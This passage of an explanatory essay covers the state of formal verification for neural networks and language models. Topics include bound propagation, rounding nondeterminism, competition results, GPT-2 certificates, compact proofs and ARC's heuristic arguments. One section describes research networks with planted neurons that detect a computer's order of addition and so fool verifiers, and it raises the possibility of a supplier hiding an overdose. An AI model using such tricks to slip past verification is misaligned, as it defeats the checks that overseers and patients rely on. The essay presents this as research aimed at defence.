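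Softmax causes a related problem for verifiers that use plain intervals. With two scores s and t, the first token's weight is e^s/(e^s + e^t). If both scores lie between −1 and 1, the weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. But a verifier that bounds the top and bottom of the fraction separately gets a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Better methods keep more of the structure. For example, the verifier in *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) uses the fact that the weights sum to 1. With the tighter softmax bounds in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), verifiers proved significantly more cases than with older linear bounds, but only on small models with simple tasks, classifying handwritten digits or movie reviews. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) says that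 transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage".

Normalization layers, which keep a network's numbers at a steady scale, add another division. A common type divides every number in a list by the list's root mean square. If a list has two numbers, each between 0.1 and 1, the root mean square also lies between 0.1 and 1, so plain intervals give a range of 0.1 to 10 for each result. The true range is 0.14 to 1.41, because a large number in the list also makes the divisor large.

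Text is hard for these methods to handle because bound propagation works on continuous ranges, whereas a prompt either contains a token or doesn't. The network represents each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To cover several tokens, a verifier can draw a box around their points, but the box will mostly contain points that correspond to no token. If one of these points leads to an overdose, the proof fails, even if no real text would cause one. A much smaller box avoids this, but it may contain only one token's point. The proof then covers a single text, which the hospital could have checked by running the model on it.

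Finally, the model's output becomes part of its next input. If the bounds can't determine which of two tokens is likelier, the verifier has to follow both. With two possibilities at every step, there are about a million possible 20-token answers, and a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before giving the dose could produce about 10^301 different texts. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because their program runs the network on exact texts and never has to compute bounds that hold for a whole set of texts.

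### How a bound becomes vacuous

A small error in one layer would be tolerable if it stayed small. The following layer shows why it might not. It takes two numbers, a and b, and replaces them with

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

Applying the layer twice gives back the original a and b. If both start between −1 and 1, they are between −1 and 1 again after any even number of layers. But plain intervals become √2 times wider at every layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. After 126 layers like the one in this example, the intervals would run from about −9 × 10^18 to 9 × 10^18, although a and b would be back at their original values.

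Linear relaxation is exact for this example because every step is linear. In a real transformer, each layer has activation functions, products of variables and divisions, and approximating each of them with lines adds error. These errors widen the ranges that enter the next layer, where even the best lines then fit less closely. The ranges don't have to grow forever, because softmax weights stay between 0 and 1 and normalization limits the size of its outputs. But once the range for every attention weight is 0 to 1, the verifier can no longer rule out any mixture of the tokens.

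The final result might be that the probability of an overdose lies between 0 and 1. This bound is called vacuous because it is correct but too loose to be useful. Even a perfectly safe model could get this result, so it doesn't suggest that the model is dangerous. Splitting the inputs into enough parts would eventually tighten the bound, but this can take far more parts than any computer could handle. Developers can also train networks so that the bounds stay tighter, but they don't usually train language models this way.

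### The hospital's computer does different arithmetic

Computers round a network's numbers, which everything so far has treated as exact. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16. bf16 can represent much larger numbers than fp16 but stores only 7 bits for the digits after the leading one. Between 256 and 512, it can therefore represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the computer rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258.

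So the order of addition can change the result. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces the differences but doesn't remove them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that higher precision can reduce variation between runs without guaranteeing identical results.

The order can also change from one run to the next. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the chip's programs split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. The same patient record can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the server. In an article that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines Lab calls this the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying results.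 It adds that the problem also affects chips other than GPUs, the type most often used for AI.

A tiny change usually leaves the likeliest token the same. But if "40" and "400" have almost equal probabilities, it can reverse their order, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that all the text that follows can then differ. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites experiments in which the batch size, the number and type of chips, and the number format all changed models' answers and accuracy, even though the models always chose the likeliest token. It also confirms an earlier finding that batch size leaves a model's internal values largely unchanged while the model processes the prompt. Typical drift is therefore small, but a proof has to allow for the worst drift that could occur.

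### "Intervals" against "blow up"

In a 2024 reply to Hatfield-Dodds's offer of a bet, in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Omohundro wrote that varying results from chips aren't a problem for formal methods in general. A proof can give an interval guaranteed to contain the result instead of predicting the exact value. If the whole interval is outside the unsafe region, the system is safe whichever result occurs. He also noted that, as far as he knew, the number formats themselves are precisely defined.

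A commenter replied that on the systems people use, such as Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit numbers, the intervals "will blow up massively" and become too wide to prove anything. The commenter argued that any useful proof would have to assume that rounding errors behave randomly, rather than as an adversary would choose them. One reason was that intervals already blow up for tiny models on toy tasks. The other was that the differences between runs are large enough to see, so an adversary who controlled all of them could probably influence a model to a dangerous extent. The tiny models are weaker evidence about rounding, because the commenter added that their intervals blow up due to imperfections in the weights, not rounding.

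Omohundro agreed that simple intervals can be much too wide. He mentioned branch and bound and methods that track how quantities depend on each other, and suggested that theorem provers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could find the true bounds. The commenter accepted that methods can improve on simple intervals, but said that tracking every dependence takes exponential time. The commenter also noted that better theorem provers can't help if the claim is false. If some order of addition turns a safe dose into an overdose, no proof can show that the dose is safe for every order.

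Both of them can be right. If a chip adds *n* terms using 32-bit numbers, a standard theorem limits the rounding error to (*n* − 1) × 2^−24 times the total size of the terms, whatever the order of addition. For 16,384 terms of equal size with random signs, this limit is about 16 times the size of one term, so the interval that Omohundro wants is easy to compute. But because positive and negative terms mostly cancel, the sum itself is typically only about 128 times the size of one term. The limit is then about an eighth of the result after a single sum, and Llama 3.1 405B performs a huge number of such sums in succession. The actual error would usually be thousands of times smaller than the limit, because rounding errors mostly cancel too.

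A proof could still succeed if the verifier could show that a safe token always leads by more than the largest possible rounding error. Because these worst-case limits are so loose, the lead would have to be very large.

### Verifiers that approved the wrong network

Later research supports part of the commenter's argument about adversaries. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish verifiers that are sound for a network as a mathematical function from those that are sound for the network as a computer runs it. They built networks that behave differently when run on a computer than they do as mathematical functions.

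Researchers took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few neurons to detect the order in which the computer adds numbers. One of these neurons adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it. In that order, the answer is 512. If the computer starts with the large number, each 1 disappears in rounding, and the answer is 0. Such a difference could make the extra neurons switch the network to wrong answers. One of the altered networks, running on a GPU with the common software library PyTorch, classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly when it received them ten at a time, but only 0.11 percent when it received them one at a time.

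Szász and colleagues then tested eight well-known verifiers in ten set-ups. All ten failed on the neuron with the 512 ones and on another that detects whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Six also failed on an intermediate version, and all ten caught the easiest one. According to the paper, the other four passed the intermediate test by luck, since nothing in their methods guarantees that they would pass.

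Someone had to plant these neurons on purpose, and the 512-ones network didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour. But Szász and colleagues also cite work in which changing the order of addition was enough to create adversarial inputs, which a network gets wrong after a tiny disturbance. The experiment matters most to a hospital that doesn't trust its supplier, because a supplier who knew how the hospital's server adds numbers could hide an overdose from the verifier.

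Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding, instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such problems. Among the tools that gave no wrong answers, ESBMC did best, settling 162 problems (18 percent) and running out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled more than twice as many but wrongly rejected between 25 and 121 safe cases, depending on the definitions it used for mathematical functions. PeSCo declared between 10 and 27 false properties true, which is a more dangerous mistake. The program is the right thing to verify, but today's tools can rarely do it, even for networks much smaller than a language model.

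### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Engineers can remove some of this uncertainty by fixing the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab published versions of the main operations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that the software that serves language models has begun to include them. *LLM-42* proposes another method, "verified speculation", but "verified" doesn't mean formally proved.

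Repeatable arithmetic leaves a verifier one function to check instead of many. Szász and colleagues proved that even simple intervals are sound for the deployed network if they follow its exact order of addition, precision and rounding. Without a fixed order, the verifier would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result. They suspect this is NP-hard, and they showed that obvious shortcuts, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always work. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point and makes rounding errors easier to bound.

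Repeatability doesn't make the intervals narrower. A repeatable model with 126 layers has the same products, divisions and bends as before, and its bounds can still become vacuous. But on a repeatable server, a complete list of results for the short form's 16,650 records is a proof, and it remains valid until someone changes the weights, the chips, the number format or the software that does the arithmetic. On an ordinary server, the list shows only what happened in one run, because a near-tie might go the other way when the server is busier.

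## How large a network has been verified, and how fast is that growing?

The largest network in the main yearly competition for neural-network verifiers has 138 million weights, while the largest language models have around a trillion. Rough extrapolations from past growth suggest that the gap could close today, in 2035, in 2052 or never, depending on which proofs count and which growth rate you use.

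### The aircraft networks, nine years later

In 2017, Katz and colleagues examined collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 weights each. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, still uses the same networks as a test. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost and set a time limit for each problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 aircraft problems, each within its 116-second limit. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool needed only about two seconds for many of the proofs. Better hardware explains some of the improvement, but the methods have clearly become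 much faster on this problem.

### What the 2026 competition covered

The competition's networks and specifications also became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. PyRAT, mainly from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679.

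The 94 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because almost a third of the problems concern networks with only about 4,000 weights. These networks are still interesting because they classify sentences, including questions that could lead a medical chatbot to give harmful advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network classifies. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting points and asked whether the network gives every point in the box the right label. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, but in 662 of them it found that the network mislabels part of the box. Its proofs for the rest cover only the small classifier, and the language model could still place a new rewording outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

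The network with 138 million weights is VGG-16, which recognises objects in photographs. In each of its 18 problems, the verifier must determine whether the label stays the same when a photograph is changed slightly. The changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 within a total time limit of six hours, which allowed an average of 20 minutes per problem.

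Smaller networks can be harder to verify. One set of problems uses image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. When the set's designer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 such problems, 5 percent were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Widening one network raised its share of undecided problems from 6.6 to 14.3 percent, but widening another made almost no difference.

### Tools that gave wrong answers

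Eight of the 13 tools lost points for incorrect answers in the main track, where a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Ladner and colleagues' count of incorrect answers combines false proofs with a much less dangerous error, reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, but its developer describes a last-minute bug that broke its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58.

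SobolBox probably produced false proofs. It can report that a property holds after a search finds no violations, and its developer calls these answers unsound. It lost points on two of 21 image-generation problems, which matches the two violations that the leading tools found and SobolBox missed. α,β-CROWN made one mistake, on a set of problems in which its own team had hidden counterexamples to catch unsound tools, while Vibecheck and PyRAT made none.

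These counts could miss some false proofs, because when tools disagree, the organisers accept a proof unless a rival tool presents a valid counterexample. They also don't yet require proofs that an independent program can check, though they name this as a long-term goal. Until they do, a hospital relying on one of these tools would have to trust a complicated program of the kind that Szász and colleagues fooled.

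Rounding also makes it harder for the competition's organisers to judge results. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required the counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

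### Transformers are far behind

The competition's standard test for transformers uses two image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 weights. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger one. The two classifiers have two or three layers and sort images into ten categories, getting about 60 percent right. A verifier has 100 seconds to prove that an image's label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale.

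α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images. The designers had already removed the images that a simple method could easily verify, so these are the harder cases. A tool called ACT claimed all 200, which may be correct, but this test can't confirm it. The designers also removed images with known violations, so there is little here to expose a tool that approves too much. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

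A few of the competition's other networks combine transformers with other types of layer. One set, which includes some transformers, has networks of up to 68 million weights. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the set's 21 problems, but these networks generate an image from five numbers, so the verifier has far fewer input dimensions to cover.

### What has been proved about GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million weights. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone slightly changes the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. Their strictest results concern only the first layer. They certified for all 60 test prompts that one attention head would keep giving the most weight to the same token if every number changed by up to 0.0005. They certified this for 95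 percent of the prompts at 0.001, and the certificates failed at 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues also report certificates that the whole model's most likely next token stays the same. The method replaces the stack of layers with a linear approximation and needs a limit on the resulting error. They estimate this error from samples and double it for safety. They found no counterexample to their certificates, but these are weaker than a proof because samples can miss the worst case. They also derived a strict limit, which is much looser. On a small four-layer test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33 percent of the strict limit, so a fully sound version would have to allow for an error at least 75 times larger.

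The next version up, GPT-2 medium, has 355 million weights. Zhang and colleagues could certify which token received the most attention in 41 percent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. Their search for violations suggests the true figure could be as high as 91 percent. These certificates don't cover the model's output.

More importantly, the permitted changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token. The only real text in the set is therefore the original prompt, which a developer could check by running the model.

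Larger changes to the input often make the property false. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21 percent of cases. No sound verifier can prove that the token stays the same in those cases. Ladner and Althoff also write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they check GPT-2 one layer at a time.

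*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead replaces part of GPT-2 with a program simple enough to verify. The proofs cover 1,280 fixed prompts and apply only to the altered model. The record may soon change again, since Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 method meant for large GPT models.

The table sets these results beside the single-prompt bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Input set | Property | Result |
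|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Large regions of 5 measurements | The advice follows given rules | 139 proved, 47 violated |
| Small control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every permitted state, described by 2–6 numbers | The system stays within safe limits | 6 proved, 6 violated |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around rewordings of one sentence | The label is right throughout | 418 proved, 662 violated |
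| VGG-16 | 138 million | Small changes to one photograph | The label stays the same | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to one image | The label stays the same | 123 of 200 proved by the winner |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 124 million in the full model | Internal changes of up to 0.0005 around one prompt | One attention head keeps its main target | 60 of 60 proved for the best head |
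| GPT-2 small, whole model | 124 million | Tiny internal changes around one prompt | The likeliest next token stays the same | Certificates that rely on sampling |
| Various language models | 4–70 billion | One exact prompt | A short response passes a fixed check | Lower and upper limits on the probability |

### When would the record reach a trillion?

From 13,000 weights in 2017 to 138 million in 2026 is an increase of about 10,600 times. That is 13.4 doublings in nine years, or one every eight months. The remaining gap is

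10^12 / (1.38 × 10^8) ≈ 7,200

which takes another 12.8 doublings. At one every eight months, verifiers would reach a trillion weights in early 2035. At one every two years, closer to the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, they would get there in early 2052.

The slower rate might be more realistic if memory is the main limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that the usual software for bound propagation has to fit a network's weights and bounds on a single chip. A trillion weights in 32-bit format take up 4 terabytes. The chip with the most memory in the 2026 competition had 24 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 167 such chips. Vorobyov and Ilyushin are adapting methods that developers already use to train large models across many chips. If this works well, the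 size record could jump.

### Why neither date means much

The first problem is that the growth rate depends on the chosen start and end points. VGG-16 has been in the competition since 2022 and is still its largest network, so the growth rate over the last four years is zero. If that trend continued, language models would never be verified.

Counting proofs about single prompts gives the opposite result. Wadhwa and colleagues had already reached 70 billion weights in 2025, 3.8 doublings short of a trillion. At one doubling every eight months, the record would reach a trillion in mid-2028. If a proof only has to cover the model's single most likely answer to one prompt, there is no gap, because one run of a trillion-weight model on a server with repeatable output already proves what the model answers to that prompt.

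You can't tell much from a network's size about how hard a proof is unless you also know the input set. Faster tools will not turn a proof about a tiny neighbourhood into a proof about all prompts. GPT-2 medium represents a prompt of eight tokens as 8,192 numbers. Suppose a box around a prompt reaches 7 percent of the way to the nearest other token, the better end of the range that Zhang and colleagues give. The box would have to be 14 times wider to include even that one token. Covering the wider box with boxes of the original size would take 14^8,192, or about 10^9,400, separate proofs. Tools would have to double in speed some 31,000 times to make up for that. Running the model on every possible eight-token text would take far less computation, though still about 4 × 10^37 runs.

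A better method might cover the wider box in one step, as verifiers do for the aircraft networks. But no one has discovered such a method yet, and the growth in parameters doesn't help predict when someone will.

The property being verified matters too. A proof that small changes to an image won't change its label doesn't show that the label is right. Likewise, the hospital could have a proof that a tiny change to a patient's record leaves the dose unchanged, and the dose could still be too high.

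### Counting the inputs that can vary

A better measure has to describe the set of inputs a proof covers, but counting those inputs doesn't work. Each image in the transformer test has 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, one proof covers up to 3^3,072 images, or about 10^1,466, but they all look like the same picture to a person.

A more useful measure would be the number of inputs that one proof allows to vary over their whole working range, for a given network size and a fixed amount of computing. The aircraft networks have five inputs, and most of the rules cover large regions rather than the full range of all five. The 2026 competition's control problems have up to six inputs and cover every permitted state. A proof about the dosing model would need to let twelve inputs vary, because the hospital's longer form has twelve questions.

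This measure was five in 2017 and six in 2026, which is no clear growth, even though verifiers have become much faster. The evidence is weak because the people who submit problems choose the sizes, and the competition wasn't designed to find the largest possible number. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding problems designed to track progress from year to year. A series of forms with six, eight, ten and twelve questions, each answered by networks of several sizes, would show much more about progress than another large image classifier.

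It would also show how quickly the computing needed for verification rises. If a verifier has to cut the range of every extra input into ten parts, going from six inputs to twelve takes a million times as much computing. For a control network with a few thousand weights, that is about 20 doublings, or 13 years at one doubling every eight months. Good verifiers split only where they have to, so the computing needed could be far less. But the dosing model would have billions of weights, so verifying it would mean handling more inputs and more weights at once.

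## Could models be understood or trained so that short proofs exist?

The competition's verifiers work from a network's weights, without an explanation of how the network does its task. To make verification easier, researchers could work out what a trained network is doing and build the proof around that, or developers could train networks whose good behaviour is easier to prove. Both approaches have worked on very small networks, but nobody knows whether a proof short enough to use exists for capable language models.

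### A transformer that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has about 8,300 weights and one layer with a single attention head, without feed-forward or normalization layers. On average, the models are right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

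There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a model on all of them. This proves the model's exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The method quickly becomes impractical for longer inputs, since using eight numbers instead of four would mean about 16.8 million times as many inputs.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out the algorithm the models had learned. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to into the output. If the input is 49, 49, 49 and 50, the 50 receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53 percent, of the attention, so it narrowly outweighs the three 49s combined. Against three 48s, it would receive about 80 percent.

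Part of this account gives a much shorter proof. Attention only averages the contributions of the numbers, so a mixture of two numbers can't cause a mistake that neither would cause alone. To show that the model is right about 12, 30, 50 and 7, for example, the computer only has to check inputs made from 12, 50 and 7 and inputs made from 30, 50 and 7. In general, it needs to check only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes 34 million operations, about four million times fewer, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.31 percent on average across the 151 models.

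Shorter proofs lose more accuracy:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, with the cheapest approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

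The averaging trick helps when two parts of a calculation share a quantity, as the two neurons in the earlier example did. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of one part into the other before bounding them. This alone doubles the accuracy they can prove, without making the proof noticeably longer.

A mistaken explanation of a model can't make these proofs wrong. Each proof consists of a general argument, which holds for every model with this architecture, and a calculation on one model's weights. If the explanation is mistaken, the calculation just gives a lower figure. The hospital could therefore accept an explanation from a supplier it doesn't trust, as long as it checked the argument and ran the calculation itself.

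But 95.31 percent would not reassure the hospital much, because the remaining 4.69 percent of records could all lead to overdoses. The proved figure would have to be 100 percent to rule out overdoses.

### Small errors that nobody can explain

The trained weights also contain small irregularities with no apparent purpose. In the matrix that determines how much attention each number receives, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Replacing the matrix with that pattern alone causes only a small error.

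That matrix is the product of four others, and the researchers also tried simplifying each of the four separately. They had to assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way, which made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the proof useless. In this model they could avoid the problem by simplifying the product instead. A deep network has nonlinear operations, including divisions, between its matrices, so the matrices can't be multiplied into a single one to simplify.

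The problem is similar to the one that makes bound propagation fail in deep networks, and understanding the main algorithm doesn't remove it. Someone also has to explain why the leftover errors don't accumulate. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that people could read.

Better explanations did help in the original experiments. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for models in which the main pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up papers and recommends the method as a general test of explanations, since a good explanation should allow a shorter proof with a tighter bound. The original experiments don't show whether this works for larger models with feed-forward and normalization layers.

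### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is now working on a weaker alternative to proof called heuristic arguments. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. A heuristic argument goes through a network step by step, as a proof would, but instead of allowing for the worst case, it treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason for a connection.

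This can help a lot, as the earlier example of a layer that turns a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 shows. Plain intervals became √2 times wider at every layer. But if a and b are uncorrelated random numbers, each with a variance of 1, then the two results are also uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The estimated variance is therefore still 1 after 126 layers, which is correct.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.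 A heuristic estimate comes with neither a proof about the weights nor a confidence interval that would rule this out.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation would be not much longer than the list of the network's weights, but people might be unable to read it. The algorithm has to reason from the network's structure, although ARC has no formal definition of this requirement.

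They might also be unable to check the explanation. ARC imagines a program that observes training and builds the explanation as the network learns, but ARC doesn't require the estimating algorithm to verify the claims in the explanation. The hospital would have to trust whoever ran that program, which it would not have to do with a compact proof.

### Beating sampling on random networks

The simplest test case is one ReLU whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by random sampling with a typical error of 0.001 takes about 340,000 samples.

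*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to networks with several layers. The method tracks averages, variances and correlations through the network, along with higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the values depart from a bell curve. For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much computing to match the best versions of the method. With four hidden layers, it needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, though in theory they would do better again if the layers were wide enough.

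The method is particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events, which matter most for safety. In one test, Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, and it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. That many samples would have had only about a 1 percent chance of including such an event.

However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. The mathematical guarantee concerns the average error across many random networks, so it doesn't cover any particular one. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, while the main experiments used ReLUs. Wu and colleagues call trained networks a key open challenge, and expect that solving it will require information about how training produced the weights. They expect the same for networks chosen maliciously. If they are right, a hospital worried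 about a hidden overdose would need accurate training records from the supplier.

ARC turned to random networks as an easier problem. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's earlier work, reports that methods using a model's internals had beaten naive sampling before the team moved to simpler models.

### A network with 432 weights

ARC has also published some tiny trained networks that it finds hard to explain. One family in its *AlgZoo* (2026) reads a list of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second-largest. The smallest network has 10 weights and makes about one mistake in 13,000, an error rate ARC can predict almost exactly from the weights. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the next network, which has 32 weights.

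A third network, with 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC found that five of its 16 neurons track maxima, such as the largest number so far or the largest apart from one recent number. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC has not explained them. ARC used the idea of tracking maxima to build a larger network by hand that is 99 percent accurate, but it still can't explain the trained network's accuracy. For most of the larger networks in the collection, including the trained one described here, ARC would consider an estimate that matches sampling "a major research breakthrough".

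The 432-weight network is much smaller than the 8,300-weight transformer that has a compact proof, but the tasks are very different. The transformer has one layer, and Gross and colleagues could accept a loose bound. The smaller network uses the same layer ten times in a row, so small errors have more chances to build up, and ARC wants an estimate as accurate as sampling.

A language model with a trillion weights is more than two billion times larger. ARC's executive director calls its research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*, and that description seems fair.

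### Replacing the network with a program

Tegmark proposes extracting a network's algorithm as an ordinary program and verifying that program instead of the network. The program wouldn't need to match the network exactly, as long as it met the specification.

Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Opening the AI black box* with a system called MIPS. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and store information from earlier items as a list of numbers. For a network that adds binary numbers, these lists formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS replaced the clusters with those bits and searched for the simplest formulas that reproduced the network's steps.

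An addition program of this kind adds two digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is at least 2. Two digits and a carry have only eight combinations, so anyone can check a single step by hand and then extend the proof to numbers of any length.

MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 30 from examples, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Today's models are far stronger, so that comparison is out of date. The choice of tasks also favoured MIPS, because Michaud and colleagues left out any that their networks couldn't learn with 100 percent accuracy.

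Language models rarely have such tidy internals. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to explain only the models' attention heads. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, each head's attention patterns on sample texts and had it write Python programs to reproduce them. Generating programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

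The best programs overlapped with the real attention patterns by an average of 69 percent in GPT-2, 74 percent in TinyLlama and 79 percent in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Encouragingly, the largest model was the easiest to match. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by as little as 16 percent. Replacing 30 to 40 percent of the heads didn't significantly reduce scores on multiple-choice tests.

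Some of those heads contributed little, though, since deleting the first quarter of the heads in TinyLlama worked about as well as replacing them. The programs also calculate only where attention goes, leaving the rest of the network, including the feed-forward layers, unchanged. Hayes and colleagues measured how well the programs imitate the heads on sample texts, but those measurements don't limit how much the programs and heads could differ on other texts. If the hospital used the altered model, it would still need a proof about everything the programs hadn't replaced.

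*Weights to Code* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by extracting readable programs from a "Discrete Transformer" designed to make extraction possible.

### The same function with an easier proof

How hard a proof is can depend on the way a network computes something, even if the results are identical. The earlier two-neuron network computed

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

for x from −1 to 1. The requirement was that y never exceeds 1.5, but plain intervals gave an upper limit of 2. Another network gives exactly the same results for every x in this range:

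y = 1 − ReLU(−x)

Here, −x lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does y. Plain intervals are now enough to prove the requirement.

Unlike ordinary training, certified training favors the second network. For each training example, the developer draws a box around the input, uses bound propagation to compute the worst output that the bounds allow, and adjusts the weights to improve that worst case. If the penalty is the amount by which the upper limit exceeds 1.5, the first network has a penalty of 0.5 and the second has none.

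In this example, making the proof easier doesn't reduce accuracy. On realistic tasks, certified training usually makes a network less accurate, and the loss tends to grow with the size of the box. The training can favour a less accurate network because its bounds are tighter. It also pushes the network to give the same answer for every input in the box. That is reasonable for slightly different photographs of the same cat, but less so when the box is large enough to contain several tokens, because changing "40" to "400" in a patient's record should often change the answer.

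### A bound of 10^264

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function's output can change. If a function f has a Lipschitz bound of K, then for any two inputs

distance between outputs ≤ K × distance between inputs

Suppose a model's dose depends only on body weight, the ceiling is fixed, and the dose changes by at most 10 milligrams for each kilogram of body weight. The hospital runs the model at every tenth kilogram from 40 to 150 and finds every dose at least 50 milligrams below the ceiling. Every weight in this range is within 5 kilograms of one the hospital checked, so these twelve runs prove that no dose in the range can exceed the ceiling. If all twelve questions on the longer form needed twelve values each, the hospital would need about nine trillion runs, which might still be feasible with a small model.

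Getting a small enough K is difficult. The simplest method multiplies the layers' bounds together, so if each of 126 layers can double a difference, the bound is 2^126, or about 10^38. Standard attention has no finite bound that covers all inputs.

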